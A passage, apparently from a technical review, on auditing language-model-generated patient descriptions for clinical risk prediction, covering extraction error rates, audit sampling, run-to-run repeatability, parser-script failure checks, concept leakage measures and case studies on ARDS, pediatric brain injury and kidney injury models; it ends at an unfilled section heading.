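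Most of Demirel and colleagues' feature tables have at least 200 columns. If a description has 200 fields and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and the average description contains two errors. For 90% of descriptions to be completely right, the error rate per field would have to be about 1 in 1,900.

Real errors tend to cluster because some records are harder to read than others. If all the errors fell in one fifth of the records, ten in each, the other 80% of records would have no errors. The error rate per field would still be 1%, so a developer should also report the share of records without any error.

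Overall accuracy can hide a problem with rare findings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a finding, and the language model outputs "yes" for 90% of the patients who have it (its *sensitivity*) and "no" for 98% of those who don't (its *specificity*).

| Answer | Patients with the finding | Patients without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 90 | 18 | 108 |
| "No" | 10 | 882 | 892 |

The model is right for 972 patients, an accuracy of 97.2%, but 18 of its 108 "yes" answers (one in six) are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had the finding, more than two-thirds of the "yes" answers would be wrong, even though the model would read the records just as well.

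A sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen fields and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The check therefore rules out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones. In general, the upper limit after n checks without an error is about 3/n, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. After only 300, the error rate could still be close to 1%, which would put at least one error in about 87% of 200-field records.

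The auditor also has to choose the right fields. A random sample of 300 answers to the yes/no question above would include only about 32 "yes" answers. Even if all 32 were correct, up to 9% of all "yes" answers could be wrong, so it makes sense to sample the "yes" and "no" answers separately.

Fields from the same record are not independent checks either. Schwethelm and colleagues handled this by treating each discharge summary as the unit. They chose the number of summaries per section with the standard formula for a proportion, assuming 80% accuracy and a margin of error of six percentage points:

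n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.06² ≈ 171

A sample of 171 summaries is enough to estimate average accuracy, but it would probably miss a fault that affects one patient in a thousand.

### How errors affect the predictor

Suppose the finding in the example raises a patient's risk of some outcome from 10% to 30%, and the extraction errors are unrelated to the outcome. The 108 patients with a "yes" then have an average risk of 26.7%, because 18 of them don't have the finding. The 892 with a "no" have an average risk of 10.2%. In a logistic regression with this one input, the weight falls from 1.35 to 1.16. Random errors of this kind make a useful input look weaker than it is.

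The predictor stays correct on average because it learned from descriptions with the same errors, but it can be far off for individual patients. The ten patients whose finding the language model missed get a predicted risk of about 10% when their true risk is 30%.

The effect is harder to predict when there are several inputs. If the field for thiazides often misses prescriptions, the model may shift weight to a diagnosis of hypertension, because many patients who take a thiazide have that diagnosis. An auditor who reads the weights would then underestimate the importance of the drug and overestimate that of the diagnosis.

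*Dementia-R1* reports that 2% of its extracted scores were wrong and that its predictions were insensitive to far more noise than this. This is reassuring for average performance, but it also means that a hospital can't rely on a fall in AUROC to show that its descriptions have become less accurate.

### Errors that differ between groups

Random errors harm patients in every group. Suppose instead that the model detects the finding in 95% of patients who have it in group A but only 70% in group B, with the same specificity, prevalence and risks as before. With 1,000 patients in each group, it misses 5 patients with the finding in group A and 30 in group B. Those 30 get a low score and may not get the care that a high score is meant to trigger.

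A common fairness check would hardly detect this. A single predictor trained on both groups gives an average predicted risk of 12.2% for group A and 11.8% for group B, and the true risk is 12% for both. The difference becomes obvious only when someone compares the descriptions with the records separately for each group.

Such differences can arise without any bias in the language model. Singh and colleagues kept only the last 8,000 characters of text for most sections, which mainly shortened the records of babies with long stays. Demirel and colleagues put the most recent visits near the top of each serialized record and clip it at 8,192 tokens, so patients with long histories lose their oldest visits. An auditor has to compare the description with the full record, because a comparison with the clipped text would show nothing missing.

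Descriptions may also be less accurate for patients who come from other hospitals. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, the system named the right drug more than 90% of the time in the hospital's own documents and 89.5% of the time in documents from four other institutions. The outside sample had only 14 documents, so the true difference could be much larger or zero.

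The most misleading errors are those correlated with the outcome. If doctors write longer notes about patients they are worried about, the language model will find more features in those notes, and a "yes" for a feature will partly measure the doctors' concern. This may improve the predictor's performance until the hospital changes how its doctors write notes.

### Repeatability

A language model picks each word from a range of likely ones, so two runs on the same record can produce different text. Developers can set the *temperature* to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely word. Asgari and colleagues did this and also fixed the random seed, as did Singh and colleagues. On a commercial service, small rounding differences between computers can still change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the text then depends on the new word.

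Demirel and colleagues don't report how much their filled rubrics vary between runs. A developer could easily measure this by filling in the rubric five times for each of 200 patients and comparing the entries field by field.

The result would depend heavily on the choice of statistic, because most fields are empty for most patients. Suppose two runs each leave a field empty for 95% of patients and agree on 95% of patients overall. Two runs that filled in the field at random for 5% of patients would already agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

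κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

Gwet's AC1, which Schwethelm and colleagues use to measure agreement between their doctors, corrects for chance differently and gives 0.94 for the same two runs. Both calculations are correct, but a vendor could report whichever gives the higher agreement. It is harder to misread a plain count of how many patients had the field filled in by either run, and how many of those got the same entry both times.

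The developer should then pass all five versions to the predictor. A change from "fatigue" to "tiredness" may barely affect the score, but a change from "no" to "not documented" could move a patient across the threshold for treatment. Murin's experiment suggests that the second kind of change is common when the wording of the instructions varies. The AUROC could be identical in all five runs even if many patients' rankings change.

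A new model version can change every description at once. Williams and colleagues gave the same 100 notes to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Hallucinations appeared in 64% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries and 42% of GPT-4's, but omissions hardly changed (50% and 47%). The median length fell from 370 words to 235. These changes are an improvement for a human reader, but a predictor trained on the longer summaries might do worse because the new text is shorter and has different contents.

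The safest approach is to run the old and new versions of the language model on a fixed set of records and compare the entries and scores before switching. If they differ much, the hospital has to retrain and revalidate the predictor, and the update may count as a change to a regulated device. Vendors also withdraw old versions, so a hospital that uses a commercial model can't always postpone the switch.

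### The 40 patients behind the rubric

The rubric is another source of instability. GPT-5 mini writes it after reading data from 40 patients, and a different 40 could lead to different fields. Even the same training data can produce a different sample, because the patients are selected using k-means clustering, whose result usually depends on randomly chosen starting points.

The same 40 patients are also the worked examples for the script that fills in the rubric and the script that converts it to a table. If none of them has a sodium result in an unusual format, neither the rubric nor the scripts will be designed to handle that format.

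Demirel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how much the choice of patients matters. Their closest experiment compared the normal rubric with one that GPT-5 mini wrote without seeing any patients. The difference was modest on average, but for pancreatic cancer the AUPRC was 0.438 with the normal rubric and 0.232 with the one written without patients. This gap suggests that a rubric's content can matter a great deal for a single task, although the 95% intervals overlap slightly because the test set has only 56 cases.

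They describe a proper test as costly. By their figures, filling in one rubric for one task costs about $50 in model fees, so ten rubrics from ten different samples would cost about $500 per task, plus a few hours of computing for each set of embeddings. A hospital that plans to use one of these models could afford that. By comparing the ten rubrics, the developer could see which fields appear in all of them and how many patients' decisions would depend on which rubric the hospital used.

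Schwethelm and colleagues had less success when they used a language model to help design the fields for their tables. They found the results unsatisfactory, so they worked out the fields with clinicians over many rounds. But their task was harder than choosing fields for one prediction, because their tables had to serve any future study.

### Language model or script

A parser script removes the variation between runs and keeps working the same way after the vendor withdraws the model that wrote it. Accuracy falls only slightly on average, but the change varies widely between tasks. For low sodium, the script's rubrics gave a slightly better AUROC than GPT-5 mini's (0.733 against 0.719). For low blood glucose, they were clearly worse (0.727 against 0.794), and the 95% intervals don't overlap.

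A gap that large suggests that the glucose script misses information that GPT-5 mini finds, perhaps because some entries don't match the script's patterns. An auditor could start with the patients for whom the two versions disagree and read their records to see which version is right.

Repeatability can create false confidence, because a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time. Schwethelm and colleagues left the output of their fixed rules out of the doctors' review because rules are deterministic and auditable, but an error in one rule could affect up to 300,000 discharge summaries in their dataset. Since such rules can be audited, they should be checked too.

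### How to audit the scripts

The riskiest instruction in the prompt for the table script is to "catch all errors, default to 0.0", because a failure can then look like an ordinary "no".

The same prompt makes many of these failures detectable. It requires the script to create a separate column for each possible answer, plus one that marks missing data. If the script does this, a field such as dialysis history produces one of the following patterns.

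| Entry in the filled rubric | "Yes" column | "No" column | "Missing" column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NA | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An entry that causes an error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three columns should add up to 1, so a sum of 0 reveals an error. An auditor can run this check on every patient in seconds. The check doesn't work if GPT-5.2, which wrote the script, left out the "No" column to save space, or if a field can hold several answers at once, such as a list of drugs. For numbers, the auditor can look for a value of 0.0 that isn't marked as missing, although 0.0 is normal for a count of drugs.

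The next step is to read the code for places where the script might hide an error. In Python, the instructions for handling an error follow the word "except", so an auditor can find them all by searching for that word. A programmer can add a line at each one that records the patient, the field and the error, then rerun the script on all the records.

Many failures produce no error message. Suppose the script looks for a number followed by "mmol/L", and the laboratory starts to report sodium in "mEq/L", an equivalent unit. The script finds no match, writes "NA" in the rubric and marks the value as missing in the table. The sums are still correct, but the woman with a sodium of 131 now looks like a patient who was never tested, and the column for a recent sodium of 134 or below, one of the most influential in the model, contains a 0.

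To find such failures, the auditor needs a second way to get the same information. For example, nearly every patient with a coded sodium result in the hospital's database from the past 90 days should have a sodium value in the table. Any exceptions should have a good explanation, such as a record that was too long. Comparing the share of missing values by month, hospital and patient group can also show when a format changed and whom it affected.

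The auditor can also plant faults on purpose. This means taking a few hundred records with known values, changing one thing at a time, and checking whether the table still comes out right:

- "131 mmol/L" becomes "131 mEq/L" or "131 (L)"
- "NA" becomes "No data", the phrase that GPT-5 mini uses for a missing entry
- a date changes from 2024-08-10 to 10 August 2024
- a second sodium result appears on the same day
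- the record breaks off in the middle of a line

The script should either produce the right value or report that it couldn't. If it produces a wrong value without a warning, the developer has to fix the script and can keep the planted example in the test set for later versions.

A better prompt would avoid the problem. Boosted trees accept blank values, so the script doesn't need to write 0.0 when it fails. It could leave the value blank, mark the field as "failed" instead of "missing", and send the record to a language model or a person.

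Schwethelm and colleagues' pipeline does something similar for the patient's condition at discharge. Its rules delete each phrase they recognize, and if any text is left, a language model processes the whole section. The rules handled 72% of these sections without the language model. When the model's output breaks a rule, such as by marking an organ system "normal" but listing an abnormal finding beside it, the program rejects the answer and prompts the model again.

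## Whether the prediction depends on what the description says

Even if a description passes every check so far (the entries are correct, a second run gives the same ones, and each has a link to the record), the score may depend on something other than those entries. In six of the seven rubric and summary versions that Demirel and colleagues tested, nobody can see how the entries affect the score, because the pipeline converts the description back into an embedding before the prediction.

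The program first puts the description into a prompt that names the prediction task, and the embedding covers that whole text at once.

### From a named field to the score

Only the table version connects named fields to the score, through boosted trees that use hundreds of columns. In Feng and colleagues' five-question brain injury model, a "yes" to loss of consciousness multiplies every child's odds by the same amount, which would raise a 10% risk to 35%. In boosted trees, however, a thiazide might raise the score only for patients whose last sodium was below 134, and another tree might partly cancel that effect for patients over 80.

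Demirel and colleagues write that the "largest-magnitude coefficients" in their hyponatremia table belong to earlier sodium measurements. Boosted trees have no coefficients, so the phrase presumably refers to a measure of importance. Such measures usually rank the columns without showing whether an entry raised or lowered one patient's score.

Even a short linear model shows only how much each answer counts toward the prediction, not what information the answer contains. An answer can contain more information than its question asks for.

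### Leakage through a feature

In *leakage*, a written feature carries more information about the outcome than the true finding does. This differs from data leakage, where the record already contains the outcome. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the true finding, F the feature as written and Y the outcome, the feature leaks when

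I(F; Y) > I(C; Y), where I(F; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | F)

H is the uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose half of all patients have a finding. Their risk of the outcome is 30%, and the risk for everyone else is 10%. The overall risk is 20%, which gives an uncertainty of 0.722 bits about the outcome. Knowing whether a patient has the finding reduces this to an average of 0.675 bits, so the finding provides 0.047 bits of information about the outcome.

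Suppose the language model adds the word "concerning" for half of the patients with the finding, and those patients have a risk of 50%.

| Text in the description | Share of patients | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finding present, concerning | 25% | 50% |
| Finding present | 25% | 10% |
| Finding absent | 50% | 10% |

The remaining uncertainty falls to 0.602 bits, so the written feature provides 0.120 bits, more than twice as much as before. The stated fact is the same, and patients with the finding still have an average risk of 30%.

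A predictor trained on this text would give a score of 50% to patients whose descriptions include the word "concerning" and 10% to everyone else. A doctor who checked the finding against the chart would confirm it every time. But if a description said only "finding present", changing it to "finding absent" would leave the score at 10%. All the predictive information is in the adjective, which the doctor cannot check against the chart.

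The adjective "concerning" may have a good basis, such as a falling blood pressure elsewhere in the record. In that case the word improves the prediction, but an auditor can't distinguish this from a case where the language model writes "concerning" because the patient is from a certain ward.

Limiting the answers to yes and no reduces leakage. Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if a model learns the findings separately from the outcome and passes on only yes or no. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found less leakage with yes/no values, but still some. A language model that fills in a rubric isn't trained on the hospital's outcomes, but it has usually learned from medical texts what predicts them. If a note is ambiguous about heart failure and the model tends to answer "yes" for patients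 who look very ill, the "yes" partly measures how ill they look.

### Summaries that already contain a prediction

In the patient summary for the sodium case, the language model has already made the prediction that the logistic regression is supposed to make. The summary describes the new thiazide as "raising the prior probability of an abnormal sodium" and ends with "Overall: elevated prior risk".

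With ten labelled patients per class, the easiest pattern for the logistic regression to learn may be whether the wording of GPT-5 mini's summary expresses concern. This would fit the finding that summaries predict better than the rubric when labels are scarce. GPT-5 mini's assessment is useful for prediction, but a doctor who checks the sodium readings in such a summary may be checking facts that affect the score mainly through that assessment.

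Deleting the opinion reduces accuracy only slightly, and hardly at all when all training labels are available. It also removes the most obvious leakage. But the edited summary of the sodium case still mentions fatigue and mild nausea, which the original called "consistent with early symptomatic hyponatremia". If GPT-5 mini mentions fatigue mainly when it predicts low sodium, the word still conveys that prediction. A rubric with a field for fatigue avoids this because the model has to fill in the field for every patient.

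The summary also gives reasons for its conclusion: the thiazide is recent, the patient has heart failure and her kidneys work normally. These reasons are medically sensible, but that doesn't prove they led GPT-5 mini to its conclusion. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a similar mistake with attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly a language model draws on each word. People often treat these weights as explanations, despite strong evidence that they don't generally reflect how a model reaches its decision.

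A developer can test written reasons by changing the record. If the developer removes the thiazide from the serialized record and the new summary still ends with "elevated", the drug wasn't necessary for the conclusion. In this case the falling sodium alone could justify the conclusion, so the test needs many patients, including some for whom the drug is the only warning sign. Even if GPT-5 mini's reasons pass this test, they explain only its own conclusion. The logistic regression could still give that conclusion a small weight and rely on other parts of the text.

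### A rewriter trained to help the predictor

*ReToP* (Lovon-Melgarejo, Damase-Michel and colleagues, 2026) trains its language model to help the predictor, whereas GPT-5 mini gets no reward for doing so. Simple rules first create several shortened versions of each record, such as one with only the latest entries and one with only abnormal results. The language model learns to produce rewrites like the most useful of these versions. It then trains together with the predictor, which makes it more likely to produce rewrites that lead to better predictions of the real outcome.

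A French summary of the work, also titled *ReToP* (Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), gives results on records from the Boston hospital database MIMIC-IV. With rewriting, the AUROC for death was 0.719, compared with 0.642 for the best classifier that used the serialized record directly. The gains were much smaller for readmission (0.721 against 0.710) and length of stay (0.806 against 0.804). When the researchers applied the trained rewriter to another intensive care database and retrained only the predictor, the advantage nearly vanished. For death, the AUROC was 0.814 with rewriting and 0.813 without.

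Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues report that the rewrites stay faithful to the record. This rules out invented facts, but the rewriter could still leak a prediction through the order of true facts. For example, it could learn to mention blood pressure first for patients who are likely to die and age first for the others, and no reader would notice. Nothing in the results shows that this happened, but the training rewards any rewrite that helps the predictor.

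The researchers also found that training can emphasize features that experts didn't expect. Such a feature may be a medical discovery or a quirk of one hospital's records, and someone would have to investigate to find out which.

The final score doesn't come from the rewrite alone, either. It mixes two predictions:

p = α × p(outcome | rewrite) + (1 − α) × p(outcome | original record)

If α were 0.5, half of the score would come directly from the original record, and a doctor who fully understood the rewrite would still know nothing about that half. The French summary leaves the balance between performance and explainability to future work.

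### How to measure leakage

Parisini and colleagues propose two scores. The *concepts-task leakage* score (CTL) is a feature's excess information about the outcome divided by the outcome's total uncertainty. In the example with "concerning", it is (0.120 − 0.047) / 0.722, or about 0.10. The *interconcept leakage* score (ICL) measures a feature's excess information about other findings, such as when an entry for heart failure also reveals how well the kidneys work.

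In one simulation by Parisini and colleagues, the outcome is positive if either of two findings is present. When training put little weight on getting the findings right, the model's value for one finding came to resemble the outcome more than the finding itself. They report that their scores predict well how a model will respond when someone corrects its findings, and better than earlier measures do.

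Makonnen and colleagues measure how much the written features add once the true findings are known:

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | F, C)

In the same example, this is 0.675 − 0.602, or 0.073 bits. To estimate it from data, they train one classifier on the true findings and another on the true findings plus the written features, then compare their errors. They tested this method on simulated data with 30 levels of planted leakage. The estimates generally followed the planted amount, and boosted trees gave the most reliable ones. Some estimates from the smallest datasets were negative, although the true value can't be negative.

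A third measure, LEAK, comes from *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sort the features by how strongly their true values correlate with the outcome, starting with the weakest, which should be nearly useless for predicting it. They train one simple classifier on the true values of the weakest feature and another on the model's values for that feature. They repeat this with the two weakest features, then three, until all the features are included. LEAK is the average advantage of the model's values over the true ones, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

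Debole and colleagues tested image models that describe a picture through named attributes and then classify it. One task was to predict the recorded gender of celebrities from 39 attributes such as hair colour. A model that learned the attributes from human labels had a LEAK of 0.41. A second model, which learned them from the answers of a small vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), had a LEAK of 0.99. The second model's attributes were much less accurate (0.51 on average, against 0.75), but both models predicted gender with an F1 score of 0.95. On photographs of birds, the corresponding LEAK values were 0.10 and 0.02, so a low LEAK on one task doesn't mean it will be low on another.

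All three measures require the true findings, which usually means doctors have to review charts. For a filled rubric, a developer could have doctors complete ten of the fields for 500 patients, then train one predictor on the doctors' entries and another on both the doctors' and the language model's entries. If the second predictor does better on new patients, the language model's entries contain information that the doctors' entries don't. That information could be leakage or facts that the doctors overlooked, so someone should check the entries where the doctors and the language model disagree.

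Free-form summaries are harder to measure because there is no fixed list of findings to compare them with. Embeddings are also hard to measure, because estimates of information become unreliable when each embedding has thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred patients.

### Whether leakage is always bad

Most researchers in this field treat leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees, arguing that the list of findings is nearly always incomplete. A model that uses only the listed findings ignores some of what it could learn from the data, so its predictions get worse.

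His main experiment uses photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for only 22 of 112 visual attributes. A model limited to those 22 attributes identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra, unnamed numbers reached 73.3% and predicted the attributes about as accurately. The two models used the attributes similarly. For a typical species, they shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, while two copies of the limited model with different random starting points shared 4.5.

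Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The extra information has to make up for what the listed findings miss, and the information about each finding has to stay in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for wrong predictions made after every finding is set to its true value. Without the penalty, the overlap fell from 4.3 inputs to 2.0, and several leaky models barely improved when he corrected their attributes. He proves that the penalty achieves the first condition under certain assumptions, but supports the second only with experiments and a plausible argument.

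Researchers have argued against leakage since at least 2021, and two groups did so again in 2025. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't a listed feature, so the model may learn to encode that information in its value for the grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

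Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the usual training method, which requires each value to predict its finding but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, one value could encode the entire record. A correction typically replaces the value with a standard number for "yes" or "no", which also erases whatever else it contained. Almudévar and colleagues therefore add a penalty for any information in a value beyond its finding.

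Espinosa Zarlenga's results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. His argument about explanation is weaker. He says that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But such a model's score follows entirely from the listed findings, so a reader can account for all of it, though not for why the patient's real risk differs from the score. He also sets aside shortcuts, such as relying on a quirk of one hospital, because every kind of neural network can learn them, but they are one of the main reasons for a hospital to audit a model.

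Both sides could accept a design that keeps the extra information separate. The predictor would add a score from the named fields to one from an embedding and display both contributions. If 12 points of a patient's risk came from the named fields and 30 from the embedding, the doctor would know that the description accounts for less than half of that risk. With enough training labels, this design may hardly be necessary for Demirel and colleagues' tasks, because predictions from their table of named features have an AUROC only about 0.02 lower than predictions from the full summary.

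### Tests on a working predictor

An auditor can learn a lot without measuring information, most simply by changing one entry and comparing the scores. In the sodium case, the auditor could raise the last reading from 131 to 138, which should lower the predicted risk. The filled rubric also lists 131 as the lowest value in 90 days, so that entry has to change to 134. Otherwise the predictor receives a contradiction of a kind that may not have appeared in its training data. In the table version, the column for a recent sodium of 134 or below has to change too.

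With an embedding, any change to the text moves the score a little. The auditor should compare the sodium edit with edits that keep the meaning, such as replacing "fatigue" with "tiredness" or swapping the order of two fields. If those edits shift the score by up to three percentage points, a two-point drop after the sodium edit doesn't show that the score depends on what the description says about sodium. Over a few hundred patients, the auditor can check whether the scores usually move in the expected direction and by a sensible amount.

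The reverse test keeps every fact in the description and changes only the language model's opinion. If replacing "elevated prior risk" with "low prior risk" changes the score more than replacing all three sodium readings does, the prediction depends mostly on the language model's guess.

Deleting a field from every description shows how much the field matters overall, but the result depends on whether the predictor is then retrained. Without retraining, the test shows whether the current predictor uses the field, while retraining shows whether the other fields contain the same information. If accuracy drops sharply before retraining but not afterwards, the predictor uses the field but could predict as well without it. Hegselmann and colleagues' deletions showed that this kind of overlap is common in medical records.

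The auditor can also try to predict the outcome from material that should be irrelevant. One way is to replace every entry with "filled" or "NA" and train a new predictor on that pattern alone. Another is to use only the length of each description. If the pattern predicts nearly as well as the full description, the original predictor may depend mostly on which tests doctors ordered. That can be legitimate, but a reader who confirms the test results is then not checking what the prediction mostly depends on. The missing-data columns in Demirel and colleagues' tables make this pattern easy for the boosted trees to use.

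Their main experiments compare whole descriptions, so they don't show how strongly the score responds to any single field.

### Corrections in the ARDS study

Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when someone changes individual features in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe form of lung failure that hospitals often fail to record. The researchers wanted to identify past cases among 1,953 intensive care patients, 1,030 of whom had ARDS according to an expert's review of their records.

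Their basic model uses laboratory values and other structured data to estimate 14 intermediate features, mostly organ failure scores, and predicts ARDS from those. An extended version adds eight yes/no answers that Llama-3, a language model, extracts from the notes. Seven concern specific findings, such as pneumonia or cardiac failure. The eighth is Llama-3's "overall impression of ARDS", so it answers the same question as the predictor.

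The eight answers reduced the number of missed cases from 77 to 22 but increased false alarms from 46 to 55. For these misclassified patients, the researchers then took the three features whose correction had fixed the most errors and replaced their values with either the true values or the averages over all training patients.

| Model and replacement | Missed cases fixed | False alarms fixed |
|---|---|---|
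| Basic, true values | 24 of 77 | 40 of 46 |
| Basic, average values | 26 of 77 | 40 of 46 |
| Extended, true values | 18 of 22 | 45 of 55 |
| Extended, average values | 17 of 22 | 10 of 55 |

In the basic model, the average patient's values fixed as many errors as the true values did. These corrections apparently worked because they moved the score away from a wrong answer, which almost any change can do. The extended model's false alarms are the exception. True values fixed 45 of them and average values only 10, which is good evidence that the content of those features matters.

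When Narain and colleagues also adjusted related features in proportion to their correlations, substituting true values fixed every error in the extended model. Substituting average values now fixed 31 of the 55 false alarms, which again suggests that many errors disappear without any correct information. A fairer test would be to make the same substitutions for patients the model had classified correctly and count how many predictions became wrong.

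The individual cases are also mixed. For one patient with ARDS, Llama-3's answers wrongly included a cardiac arrest, and the predictor ruled out ARDS. Correcting that answer changed the prediction to ARDS. This is how corrections should work, because a doctor can look up whether a patient had a cardiac arrest. For a patient without ARDS, the researchers fixed a false alarm by changing the language model's answer about ARDS itself from yes to no. A doctor who can make that correction already knows the patient doesn't have ARDS, so the predictor isn't needed.

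Narain and colleagues conclude that the answers from the notes reduce leakage, partly because the mutual information between predictions and true diagnoses nearly tripled. But this mainly shows that the predictions improved, and a leaked diagnosis would improve them too. They also found that the average ICL fell from 0.015 to 0.010, while the average CTL rose from 0.012 to 0.020, a difference they don't consider material. Both averages cover only the 14 features from structured data, so they leave out the overall impression of ARDS, which is the answer most likely to leak.

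Narain and colleagues also expected little leakage from the notes because clinicians wrote them independently of the study's labels. But the expert who assigned the labels had read the notes, and discharge summaries often state the final diagnosis. This is acceptable, and even useful, for finding past cases. But a hospital predicting ARDS during a stay wouldn't have the discharge summary yet. Narain and colleagues plan to train on data from a limited period in future work.

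## What clinicians find and miss when they review the descriptions

The researchers who corrected features in the ARDS study already knew which predictions were wrong. A clinician who reviews a description has to find the error first, and the chance of finding it depends a lot on what they are reviewing. A few experts can spend hours reviewing a rubric or a list of concept questions, and they can use the outcomes of past patients. A clinician reviewing one patient's description usually has seconds or minutes, and nobody knows that patient's outcome yet.

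### The brain injury model, round by round

The most detailed account of expert review comes from HACHI, the method Feng and colleagues used to build the five-question brain injury model. In each round, a search similar to BC-LLM's produces a linear model with a new set of yes/no questions. The team then opens a web page showing the questions and their weights, the language model's answers for each patient, the patients with wrong predictions, and the accuracy on held-out data. After a meeting, the data scientists change the prompts, the data or the code and start the next round.

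The team started with 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without one, from two campuses of the same children's hospital.

| Round | AUROC | What the team noticed | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | A question about a "brain bleed", and one about whether the note mentions the Glasgow Coma Scale | Removed children who already had scan results; required questions about the patient, not the note |
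| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Required the sign of each weight to match medical expectations |
| 3 | 0.90 | AUROC of 0.93 at Oakland and 0.71 at Mission Bay | Gave the two campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | AUROC of 0.93 at Oakland and 0.80 at Mission Bay | Nothing; they kept this model |

The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how conscious a patient is, but the first-round question was only whether the note mentioned it. Doctors may record a coma score more often when a child looks badly hurt, so a "yes" could partly reflect the doctor's concern.

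To prevent data leakage, the team used only the history and examination part of the doctors' notes, and included other notes only if staff had written them before the scan. Neither precaution worked for children who came from other hospitals, because they arrived with a diagnosis. Removing the 96 of 400 cases with earlier scan results lowered the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.90, so a hospital that monitored accuracy alone would hardly have noticed the problem.

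The change after the second round is less convincing. The positive weight on a normal coma score reflected some problem, perhaps again with when doctors choose to record the score. The new rule rejects any question whose weight has an unexpected sign, which removes the question without revealing the cause. It would also reject a real risk factor that surprised people. The expected sign also comes from the language model rather than the clinicians.

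The gap between the campuses had a plausible medical explanation. Loss of consciousness was a good sign of brain injury at Oakland, a trauma centre that receives the more serious cases, but not at Mission Bay, and three quarters of the children came from Oakland. In the third model, a "yes" to loss of consciousness multiplied the odds of injury by about 77 (e^4.34). Equal weighting reduced this factor to about 5. Mission Bay's AUROC is still well below Oakland's, and it is uncertain because the dataset included at most about 176 children from that campus, some of whom the team needed for training.

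The final model includes a question about whether the child has a head trauma, which seems pointless in a dataset of children with head injuries. The team read the language model's answers and found that 5% of the cases had no reliable history, such as an abandoned child whose injury nobody had witnessed. The question has little effect on the prediction, since its weight of 0.08 changes the odds by only 8%.

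### The kidney injury model

An anaesthesiologist, a data analyst and two data scientists used the same method to predict acute kidney injury in the week after general surgery. They had the preoperative notes of 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who didn't, and chose a model with ten questions.

The first round reached an AUROC of only 0.60. All ten questions were about the patient, because the default prompts had told the language model to focus on patient characteristics. The team knew that the type of operation often matters more, so they added surgical factors to the prompts, which raised the AUROC to 0.70. The original prompts had left out necessary information, as the hyponatremia rubric did when it lacked a field for heart failure.

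The team then objected that some questions were too vague. Two clinicians could easily disagree about what counts as a "respiratory condition" or "high-risk surgery". In the third round, the questions had to include examples, such as an expected blood loss of more than 500 mL for major surgery. The clinician also suspected that home medications would help, so the team added them to the prompts. None of the final ten questions was specifically about medications. The AUROC rose to 0.73.

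Feng and colleagues suggest that the clearer definitions caused this last improvement. But on patients from a later period, the models from the three rounds scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. These results strongly support adding the surgical factors but provide no evidence that the third round improved prediction. Clearer questions are still useful if clinicians will answer them at the bedside.

### How much the reviewers contributed

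Feng and colleagues compared both models with established scores and with models built from lists of risk factors. The lists came largely from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for medical questions, and stood in for the advice of an expert consulted only once.

| Model | Brain injury | Kidney injury | Kidney injury, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established score | 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.67 |
| One-off list | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
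| HACHI, final round | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The established score for brain injury is PECARN, a widely used rule for deciding which children need a scan. Its designers wanted to miss as few injuries as possible, so AUROC is not the fairest measure of it. At the same sensitivity, HACHI's final model still had better specificity than PECARN.

These comparisons don't isolate what the clinicians added, because no other team ran the same number of rounds without clinicians. No second clinical team reviewed the same models to see if it would find the same faults. Both teams came from one institution and used historical data. The researchers selected roughly equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the predicted probabilities before using them.

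Each round of review took about one to two hours. If all five members of the brain injury team took part in all four rounds, the total was 20 to 40 person-hours, which is little time to spend finding faults that would have affected every future patient.

The studies don't show what the teams missed, because nobody planted faults for them to find. The published weights contain at least two oddities that are absent from the published feedback. In the first brain injury model, being "seizure-free" raised the predicted risk (weight 1.10). In the first kidney model, a low hematocrit, a sign of anaemia, lowered the predicted risk (weight −1.01), although doctors would normally expect anaemia to raise it. Both questions were gone by the next round, so they did no lasting damage.

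Clinicians gave high relevance ratings to Feng and colleagues' BC-LLM questions, but those ratings are weaker evidence than a review like this, because clinicians would probably have rated the "brain bleed" question highly too.

### Reading the hypertension rubric

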